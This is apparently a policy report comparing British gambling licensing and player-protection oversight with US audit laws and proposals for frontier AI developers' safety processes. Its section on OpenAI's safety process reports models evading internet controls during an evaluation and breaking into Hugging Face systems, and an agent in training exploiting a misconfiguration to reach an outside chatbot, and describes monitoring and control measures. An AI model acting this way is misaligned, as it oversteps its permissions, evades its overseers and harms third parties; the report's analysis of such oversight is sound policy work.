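# Gambling regulation of player-protection algorithms as a precedent for accrediting frontier AI developers' safety processes

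## Gambling licences, AI safety processes and what accreditation means

Many governments require companies to hold a licence to sell gambling, and attach safety duties to the licence. A licensed gambling company, or operator, must have an outside laboratory test its games and must use systems, often software, to look for customers whom gambling may be harming. Some jurisdictions also require an outside body to accredit the operator's whole player-protection programme, which means formally finding that it meets a stated standard.

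Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, have internal safety processes, and in 2026 US states began to legislate for third-party audits of these processes. An outside auditor has to judge a process that the company designs, staffs and largely documents itself, a problem with which gambling regulators have some experience. Little published work compares the two fields, so any lesson for AI is mostly an inference from the primary documents on each side.

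### The British gambling licence

Great Britain bans commercial gambling but exempts licence holders. Under *Part 3 General offences* of the Gambling Act 2005, anyone who provides facilities for gambling commits an offence unless an exception applies. The exceptions include private and non-commercial gaming, but an ordinary gambling business needs an operating licence, which protects it only while it complies with the licence's terms and conditions. A company that breaches a condition can therefore be committing the offence. The maximum punishment is a fine, 51 weeks in prison (six months in Scotland), or both.

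The Gambling Commission is the regulator that grants operating licences. The Act gives licensing three aims, which Barnsley Council summarises as keeping crime out of gambling, making sure gambling is fair and open, and protecting children and other vulnerable people from harm or exploitation.

The Commission sets out much of the detail in its own codes of practice. Section 82 of the *Gambling Act 2005* makes compliance with any relevant "social responsibility" provision in those codes a condition of every operating licence. Other code provisions do not bind operators automatically, according to the explanatory notes to the Act. The duty to watch for harmed customers is a social responsibility provision, so an operator that neglects it breaches its licence.

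The Commission deals with breaches under the part of the Act headed *Review*. It can review a licence for any reason it thinks appropriate, even if it doesn't suspect the company of anything, but it must notify the company first and hear its side. Afterwards it can issue a warning, add or change conditions, impose a financial penalty, or suspend or revoke the licence. It can impose a penalty only if the company has breached a licence condition. It can suspend or revoke a licence on wider grounds, which include failure to cooperate with the review and unsuitability, which the Commission may judge by the company's integrity, competence and finances. If it suspects that such grounds exist, it can suspend the licence during the review. The Gambling Commission's *Indicative sanctions* (2025) reserves revocation for cases where nothing else would protect consumers and maintain public confidence.

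The Commission can also demand records to check compliance or suitability, and an operator that refuses without reasonable excuse commits an offence. A private accreditor can demand records only if a statute or contract gives it that power.

### The algorithm that runs the game and the algorithm that watches the player

An online casino uses a random number generator (RNG) to decide the outcome of each game. The Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021) describe two further steps. Scaling converts the raw number into the range the game needs, for example from 1–100,000 to 1–52 for a pack of cards. Mapping then turns the scaled number into an outcome, such as a symbol on a slot machine's reel. *RTS 7* requires that the results be "acceptably random" and that this can be demonstrated to a high degree of confidence.

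The other important figure is return to player (RTP), the share of stakes that a game pays back as winnings over the long run. For a game with a £1 stake and no skill involved, it is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. Suppose such a game pays £5 one time in ten and £45 one time in a hundred. Its RTP is (0.1 × 5) + (0.01 × 45) = 0.95, or 95%, and the operator keeps an average of 5p of each pound staked.

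The designer fixes these numbers in advance, so a laboratory can test the game against them. The Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021) assigns this work to test houses, which are laboratories approved by the Commission. A test house verifies the mathematics, analyses the source code and plays the game. It may also run the game automatically very many times and compare the actual RTP with the expected one. A new game cannot go live until the Commission has the test report.

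A player-protection algorithm uses account data to flag customers whom gambling may be harming, and may trigger action. Much of the harm (debts, lost sleep, arguments at home) happens where the operator cannot see it, so the software relies on markers of harm, which are recorded behaviours, such as rising deposits, treated as signs of it. These algorithms have no equivalent of the 95%. The closest British rule requires operators to check that the number of customers they contact is at least in line with the known rate of problem gambling for that activity. An operator could meet this minimum and still be contacting the wrong people.

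The Gambling Commission has not filled this gap with a rule on AI either. *The Commission's approach to Artificial Intelligence* is a first step towards understanding how operators use AI and regulating it where appropriate, but it contains no technical test that an operator's software would have to pass.

### One customer, from deposit to intervention

The steps below follow the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023). The customer, Maria, and all the figures are invented.

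Maria opens an account with an online casino in March and deposits £20. The operator must monitor her play from that moment. For two months she deposits £20 most Fridays and plays the slots for an hour or so. One night in May she makes four deposits totalling £340 and plays until four in the morning. The following week she removes a deposit limit she had set for herself and asks customer service when her next bonus is due. British operators must track indicators that include spending, time, use of the account's control tools and contact with staff. This casino's software combines them into a score, and Maria's score crosses the threshold the casino has set for moderate risk.

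The casino starts with a light response, sending Maria a message with her spending for the month and a link for setting a new limit. The software then checks for a change in her play and detects none. Ten days later she deposits £900 over a weekend, which the casino's own rules class as a strong indicator of harm. An automated process stops all marketing and bonus offers to her and caps her deposits. A member of staff must review these automated steps, and Maria must have a chance to contest them. The staff member phones her, and depending on how the call goes, the casino may keep the cap, tighten it or close her account. The casino must then assess whether the intervention worked, both for her and across its customers generally.

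Every game Maria played could have been fair, and the test house's reports would be the same whether the casino phoned her in May, in August or never. To judge how the casino treated her, an assessor would need her account history, the software's thresholds, the notes from the call and some idea of what happened to similar customers the software did not flag. The casino holds nearly all of this information, and it also defines what counts as a strong indicator.

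### What a frontier developer's safety process consists of

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of these documents by the research organisation METR, lists features including a timetable for evaluations, an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model's capabilities, conditions for halting development, and some form of internal and external oversight. METR also notes that each policy is unique, which suggests that an assessor could not use the same checklist for every company.

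A framework usually starts from capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

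Evaluations determine whether a model is above or below a threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, reports that Astra is the first model the company has rated Critical, in this case for cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find new security holes in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. That finding triggered the stronger safeguards.

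OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, explains how the remaining parts fit together. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the statement in detail. A model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage.

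During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment (the model's disposition to behave as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access, monitors them throughout, and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. In internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Because of this access, OpenAI first tests the model for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and for how easy it is to monitor. A model that writes out an intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that does not. Before external deployment, OpenAI runs further evaluations and publishes a report of the results, and outside testers examine the most capable models. After release, AI agents and human investigators look for misuse across accounts.

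The last part is incident response. OpenAI says it investigates any failed safeguard, whether or not harm followed, and discloses the case where possible and appropriate. Two incidents gave it reason to tighten its rules. In July 2026 its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after 2.5 hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

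Much as in Maria's case, software raises a flag, a person reviews it, and the company acts and then looks at what went wrong. An outsider also faces a similar difficulty, because the timings come from OpenAI's own account and there is no agreed standard for judging whether 2.5 hours was quick enough.

Reviews can also pass a model that later misbehaves. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported that OpenAI had paused staff use of a long-running model after monitoring caught behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. An assessor's verdict on the whole process would therefore depend on how much weight they gave to the tests and to the monitoring.

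OpenAI would like to justify decisions of this kind with safety cases, which its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". The company thinks structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

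In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so an assessor who reports that the company "follows its framework" would have to say which one.

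### Five terms that are easy to confuse

People use several words loosely for approving a company or its products. The table gives the meanings relevant here. Its examples come from British gambling, except the one for accreditation, which is hypothetical.

| Term | Example | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Licence**: a regulator's legal permission to carry on an activity, with conditions | The operating licence of Maria's casino | The casino may trade. The Commission may have granted the licence long before the casino adopted its present monitoring software. |
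| **Certification**: a finding that one version of a product passed a stated test | A test house's report on a new slot game | The report covers that version of the game, and gives no information on how the casino treats the people who play it. |
| **Accreditation**: an outside body's formal finding that an organisation's safety process meets a stated standard | A finding that the casino's monitoring, staff training and customer calls together meet an accreditor's standard | The process can meet the standard and still miss Maria. The finding also has no bearing on whether the games are fair. |
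| **Assessor approval**: a finding that a test house or auditor is competent and independent | The Commission's list of approved test houses | A laboratory's place on the list does not mean that any particular game has passed. |
| **Audit**: an examination of records and practice, usually over a set period, that ends in a report | The annual security audit of an online operator | An operator can have an audit and do badly in it. The Commission receives the report only if it asks, or if the audit identifies major non-conformities. |

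"Accreditation" is the most confusing term, because standards bodies use it to mean the approval of assessors. When a casino advertises games "tested by an accredited laboratory", the accreditation covers the laboratory, not the casino's conduct.

The same mistakes are easy to make with AI. An outside group that tests one model before release is doing something close to certification, and its results may not hold for the next version. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and let four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on access, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Under the definitions above, this is closer to an audit. It is not accreditation, because accreditation requires a stated standard for the process to meet.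 Safety cases are the obvious candidate for that standard, but OpenAI is still building towards them.

British regulation lets a slot game go live on the basis of a test house's report, so in effect it treats an outsider's finding about the game's fairness as reliable. It is harder to say whether, and under what conditions, anyone can rely on an outsider's finding about the internal safety processes behind the call to Maria and OpenAI's release reviews. In those cases the company supplies most of the evidence, sets many of the thresholds, and can change the system a week after the assessor has left. Legislators who want third-party audits of frontier developers have to decide how much of that to leave to the company.

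## What AI audit laws and proposals require

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, and developers must start hiring auditors in 2028. In September, California passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Most other measures are drafts, studies or voluntary commitments.

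The measures differ most in what auditors must judge. Some would have auditors check only whether a developer kept its promises, while others would also have them judge whether those promises were good enough.

### The Illinois audit

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California and New York use the same two figures in their frontier AI laws, although New York adds a minimum spend on computing (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and need an auditor from about the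 beginning of April.

Each large developer must publish a safety framework, which the act calls a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

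The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that contains these duties. The auditor can easily establish whether the framework covers all ten subjects, whether the developer reviewed it during the year, and whether each new model came with the required transparency report. The act also obliges the developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has the harder task of comparing what the company did with what it promised.

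The act does not set a capability threshold or a minimum level of safeguards. Suppose one developer promises to have biologists test whether each new model can help with weapons, but skips the test once because a competitor is about to launch. A second developer promises only an automated quiz and always runs it. The auditor would have to report a deviation at the first company and might find nothing wrong at the second, even though the first probably knows more about the dangers of its models. In Britain, by contrast, the Gambling Commission writes the social responsibility provisions that bind every operator, so a casino cannot avoid them by rewriting its own policy.

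Auditors in Illinois have some room to go further. Their report must contain a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The law firm DLA Piper points out in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that the act does not define "internal controls". A demanding auditor could read the term broadly and report that a company's release reviews are too weak to catch violations of its framework, while another could accept an organisation chart as sufficient evidence.

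The act is also vague about how auditors should work. It requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase familiar from financial auditing, which has detailed rulebooks. AI auditors have much less guidance. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023.

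The developer chooses its auditor without official approval. The firm must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer still pays the fee, and this arrangement is disputed.

Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case over the audit or the framework. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include not having an audit, not publishing a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and not complying with the company's own framework. After a hearing, the state's emergency management agency can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing a required statement of its identity,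 owners and contacts, or for not correcting false information in it. A bad audit report carries no penalty in itself, but the conduct it describes may be a violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The act gives no one the power to block a model's release because of an audit.

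### What the auditor can see and what the public can read

The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or restricting note-taking and copying. The Illinois General Assembly did not list access to staff or models, so an auditor who wanted to interview engineers or test an unreleased model would have to persuade the developer that this was reasonably necessary.

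The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and set out the auditor's methods and the information reviewed. It must also name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

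The developer redacts the audit report itself and may remove whatever it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper finds no provision that gives the state an explicit right to the unredacted report. The act does exempt unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" state officials from freedom of information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some, though they did not say how. The Gambling Commission, by contrast, has an explicit power to demand an operator's records.

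*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for comparing audits of different depth. They range from AAL-1, which involves audits of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, which involves continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor.

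At higher levels, the auditor needs more access and has to take less on trust. A short audit of one system can rely largely on documents, interviews and test access that the company arranges. To rule out deception, an auditor would need ongoing access to internal records and systems, so that it could check the company's account against evidence the company did not select.

The Illinois audit appears to belong near the lower end of this scale. It is annual, and the auditor relies mainly on materials that the developer holds and hands over. It is broader than a system audit in that it covers the company's internal controls. But an auditor who reads files in a supervised room has few ways to discover that one is missing if the set looks complete.

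### California's laws on auditors

California legislators tried several times before 2026 to require AI audits, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 813* (2026) lists the attempts. A draft of SB 53, the frontier AI law that California enacted in 2025, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year to assess whether they were following their own safety protocols, but the final law left this out. Early versions of bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care also required audits, but later versions did not. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct audits, what standards they must apply, and how to keep them independent, competent and accountable.

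The two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 are meant to supply that framework. According to the text published by GovBuddy, *SB 813* (2026) does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to engage an auditor. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading.

SB 813 creates a category of approved auditor, the independent verification organisation (IVO). California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for becoming one by 1 January 2028. An applicant has to show its qualifications and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. The agency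 must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, taking into account matters such as misrepresentation, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses.

This is assessor approval, and it resembles the Gambling Commission's list of test houses. But a British test house applies technical standards that the Commission has written, whereas an IVO uses its own methods and the state decides whether to designate it.

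An earlier version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A "minimum compliance standard" would have covered what state law requires, and an "advanced safety standard" would have covered whether a system substantially exceeded that minimum. The advanced standard's criteria included whether the remaining risk was appropriate to the system's purpose and foreseeable misuse, and whether the company had adopted and followed suitable internal safety protocols. An IVO's finding that a developer met such a standard would have come close to accreditation. The enacted law omits the commission and the two tiers. It provides for working groups to help identify standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

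A developer might still hire an IVO to help its reputation or its position in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The audit could therefore help either the developer or the person suing, depending on what it found.

The second law, *AB 1405* (2026), as published by CalMatters, regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must register with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications it holds, an operating procedure and a description of its services of no more than 500 words. Auditors do not have to pass an examination, so registration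 is weaker evidence of competence than designation as an IVO. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

AB 1405 is stricter about conduct. An auditor cannot evaluate a system or control it helped design. It also cannot assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individuals cannot seek a job with the company while auditing it. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules instead. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for a violation, after giving notice and a chance to correct it.

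Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must describe its limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. This requirement would be useful in any audit of a frontier developer. A company could still withhold a set of safety tests, but the auditor would have to report the gap if it knew about it. However, the report goes to the company, and the bill does not require the company to publish it.

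MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, described the California laws as a first step in creating the infrastructure for later audit requirements. That infrastructure will arrive late for Illinois, where the first audits can begin on the day of California's deadline for publishing its criteria for IVOs, a year before registration becomes compulsory.

### Studies and pending proposals

The Transparency Coalition reports that Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to investigate and recommend legislation for licensing IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. DLA Piper cites the Virginia law as SB 384 and similarly describes its purpose as evaluating whether an IVO scheme is feasible and what effect it would have. In evidence quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the trade group TechNet also mentions a pilot programme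 in Connecticut under SB 5 and an IVO proposal in Ohio.

The main federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would require much more than Illinois does. According to the committee's summary, a large frontier developer would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would verify compliance with the act and assess whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation were adequate. It would have timely access to unredacted materials, personnel and records. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, discipline them, receive their results and refer matters to the Attorney General.

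Under this draft, the invented developer with the automated quiz could fail, because an IVO could accept that the company had run the quiz every time and still report that a quiz was an inadequate test. To judge companies consistently, IVOs would need to agree on what is adequate, and the draft directs the Center to develop guidelines and voluntary standards. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that no one had formally introduced the draft in Congress.

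Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced California's next proposal, the ASSURE Act (AB 1), on 7 December 2026. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large frontier developers, which the bill defines as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release, and the state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

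The main change from Illinois is that the state, not the company, would assign the evaluator. OpenAI's embedded assessors also work inside the company, but OpenAI chose to let them in. An evaluator present all year could also see decisions as staff make them. This is closer to the continuous verification at the top of Brundage and colleagues' scale, but it would still fall short if the company controlled which systems and meetings the evaluator could access.

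The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed mandatory outside testing of the largest models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. His proposal, which he modelled on aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards.

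Anthropic also published a framework for legislators that would require developers to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the company's most capable models and be entitled to reasonable answers to relevant questions. It would then say in a published review whether the report's analysis was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether it disagreed with the company's estimate of the risk. Illinois has no equivalent check on redactions, so readers there have to rely on the developer's description of what it has removed.

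The European Union takes another approach in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign the safety and security chapter commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test those models, in addition to their own testing. A developer can do without external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched for qualified evaluators in good time and found none. Signatories also commit to giving outside evaluators adequate free access to their models after release. These evaluators examine a model's risks, so their work is closer to certification than to an audit of the company.

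### Compliance, accreditation and voluntary schemes

The table sorts the measures by whether developers must take part and what the outsider judges. The last column uses the terms from the previous section where they fit.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must developers take part? | What the outsider judges | Type of scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois act | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Compliance with the act and with the developer's own framework | Compliance audit |
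| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by January 2028 | No | Risks of AI systems, by the IVO's own methods | Assessor approval |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with compulsory registration from 2029 | No, but auditors must register | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Registration and conduct rules for auditors |
| Virginia law | Law | No | Nothing yet | Study |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, twice a year | Compliance, and whether the framework and practices are adequate | Compliance audit with an element of accreditation |
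| California ASSURE Act | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Yes, if large | Developers' safety, through state-assigned evaluators inside the company | Continuing oversight |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Yes | The developer's risk report and its claims | Review of risk claims |
| EU Code of Practice | In use | Only signatories, with exceptions | Risks of particular models | Model evaluation |

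None of the enacted US laws accredits a developer's safety process. Illinois comes closest to an obligation but largely lets the developer decide what the standard contains. California approves or registers auditors but gives them no standard to hold developers to. The Great American AI Act would have outsiders judge whether a developer's safety process is adequate, as accreditation requires. It would still need a standard specific enough that two IVOs would reach the same verdict on the same company.

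### Objections to mandatory audits

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection treated this as a reason to build the missing framework. The enacted laws contain some of what the associations wanted, including rules on independence and a way to remove bad auditors. The associations also asked for a duty to protect confidential business information. AB 1405 as enacted imposes no general duty of this kind, although licensed accountants have one under their professional rules and the agency may adopt further standards.

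The shortage of auditors is a good reason to delay an audit requirement, and Illinois allowed about 18 months between signing the act and the first audits. It is a weaker reason never to impose one, because few firms will train specialists for work that no one has to buy. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory, which would also give auditors some practice.

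The Chamber of Commerce also objected to having a seven-member commission write the standards, saying that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI. Supporters replied that a standing commission could update its standards, whereas technical requirements written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. The legislature met the Chamber's objection by removing the commission, but this also removed the part of the bill that would have given auditors standards for judging whether a developer was safe.

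There is also a technical objection. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. These weaknesses matter most for the schemes that would tell the public most. An Illinois auditor can establish that a company ran a promised test without knowing whether the test measures anything important, but an IVO that had to judge adequacy would need to determine whether it does.

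TechNet's main concern was that developers operating across state lines could face conflicting sets of state "best practices" without any clear gain in safety. But so far, DLA Piper finds the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws very similar apart from the audit, and describes them as an emerging de facto national standard. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept audits prepared for similar requirements if they meet its own. Illinois officials can designate a federal law or guidance document as a substitute for the state's requirements if it includes audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chose the federal substitute but failed to meet its requirements would violate the Illinois act.

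Congress could also override the states. According to Newsweek, the Great American AI Act would preempt state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years after enactment. If Congress passed it in 2027, the preemption would be in force when Illinois audits are due to start. Developers would then have one set of rules and, as the bill is written, a more thorough audit. But if negotiations weakened the federal audit and kept the preemption, the country could lose the only binding requirement among the state laws described here.

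*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on implementing SB 53, warns that legislating before anyone knows what works could entrench ineffective policies, while delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. They would let companies design their own risk management, make them disclose the evidence behind it, and give public bodies the power to verify their claims. The resulting evidence can then inform stricter rules. The report says California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

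This is also the best defence of the Illinois audit. Even if a developer writes an undemanding framework, an annual report on whether it complied would give legislators better information than the company's own assurances. But if redactions leave little beyond "substantially complied" in the published reports, neither the public nor the next legislature will learn much from them.

Other critics think such audits are too weak. Bauer-Kahan's office points out that after a year of SB 53, it was unclear whether any of the recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, met the law's threshold for a report to the government. Much of what the public knew came from the companies' voluntary disclosures. Annual audits would not have changed that, since an auditor who arrives months later sees mainly the records the company kept. The ASSURE Act's embedded evaluators are meant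 to address this problem, but they would need enough independence and technical skill to challenge the staff they work beside every day.

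## Choosing what to assess

Britain requires an outside laboratory to test an online casino's games, but not its deposit limits or the software it uses to look for customers at risk. Anyone designing an audit must similarly choose which parts of a frontier AI developer an outsider should examine and which the developer can check itself.

### What Britain sends to outside assessors

The British Gambling Commission's testing strategy has a table that divides the technical standards for online gambling between independent assessors and operators. These are the main entries in the current version.

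| Subject | Who checks it |
| --- | --- |
| Random number generators, and the mathematics and code of games | An approved test house, before release |
| The operator's monitoring of how games perform after release | An approved test house, every year |
| Live dealer operations, in which a person deals cards or spins a wheel on video | A gambling regulator or a test house |
| Information security | A qualified independent auditor, every year |
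| Spending limits and other responsible-gambling tools | The operator, before release |
| Product features that could encourage harmful play, such as automatic play | The operator, before release where appropriate |
| Technical defences against cheating and collusion | The operator, before release |
| Information for customers about rules, odds and past play | The operator, on the live product |

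A recent rule change left this division in place. Focus Gaming News' *British gambling operators granted more time to prepare* reports that new requirements on tools for managing gambling began in October 2025, and that a second phase, on deposit limits, is due by the end of September 2026. An earlier version of the Gambling Commission's table listed two standards on spending limits and the current one lists five, but operators are still responsible for testing the limits.

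Operators can test their own products only if they follow the Gambling Commission's good practice for developing, testing and releasing software. Otherwise, a test house must test them. The Commission's *Test Houses*, a 2026 reply to a freedom of information request, says the regulator assesses operators' controls where test houses do not cover a standard, but does no technical testing of its own. An operator could therefore release a deposit limit that no outsider had tried to exceed.

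The Gambling Commission says the split reflects how easy it is to see whether a system complies and how much damage non-compliance could do. Anyone can see whether a casino has published the rules of a game, but fairness is much harder to observe. In the £1 game described earlier, which has an RTP of 95%, the result of a single spin has a standard deviation of about £4.67, so the average over *n* spins has a standard error of £4.67/√*n*. If the RTP slipped to 93%, the missing 2p a spin would exceed two standard errors only after about 218,000 spins. A player making ten spins a minute would need more than 360 hours to notice. By contrast, a customer who sets a deposit limit of £50 and then manages to deposit £80 knows at once that the limit has failed.

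The Gambling Commission also considers how likely non-compliance is, how it can be checked, and how much of a burden the checks impose. That burden is probably why a lottery that takes no more than £250,000 a year in online entries does not need an outside test of its RNG. The revenue threshold in the Illinois act similarly spares small AI companies the cost of an audit.

Player-protection algorithms would be strong candidates for outside assessment if only visibility and impact mattered. Maria cannot see her risk score or the threshold her casino has chosen, and a badly chosen threshold could cost her thousands of pounds. Yet the table has no entry for this kind of software. One formal explanation is that the table covers technical standards, while the duty to watch for harmed customers is in a separate code of practice. The strategy gives no other reason, but the larger obstacle is probably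 that a laboratory has no equivalent of the 95% to test against.

Britain does have outsiders assess some processes. Security auditors examine how a company manages its information, using requirements drawn from the international standard ISO 27001. Test houses examine how operators monitor their games, which includes comparing the actual return to player (RTP) with an expected figure. Both kinds of assessor use a benchmark set in advance. The closest equivalent for player protection comes from Canada.

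### How RG Check works

The Responsible Gambling Council (RGC), a Canadian non-profit, launched the RG Check accreditation programme in 2011. It covers an operator's whole responsible-gambling programme, including its policies, staff training, marketing and help for customers. RGC's *Best Practice Made Better* (2025) reports that 68 accreditations of online sites and 65 of physical venues were active in 2024.

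Ontario opened its online market to private operators in April 2022 and made RG Check compulsory for them. Each operator signs an agreement with iGaming Ontario, the provincial agency that runs the market, and the Government of Ontario's *Schedule* to a 2024 order lists accreditation among the agency's requirements. Accreditation is therefore a contractual duty, in addition to the rules of the provincial regulator, the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO).

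According to the Responsible Gambling Council (RGC)'s *RG Check Accreditation Process*, the assessment of an online site begins with an agreement on scope and a handbook of roles and deadlines. RGC staff then collect documents, conduct interviews, survey employees and players, and carry out a technical assessment. They analyse how the operator manages its programme, score it, and send the operator a draft report for comment. A separate accreditation panel reviews the final report before the operator hears the decision.

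A site that doesn't meet the standard has six months to address the problems and request a reassessment. Accreditation lasts three years, and the operator completes an update checklist each year.

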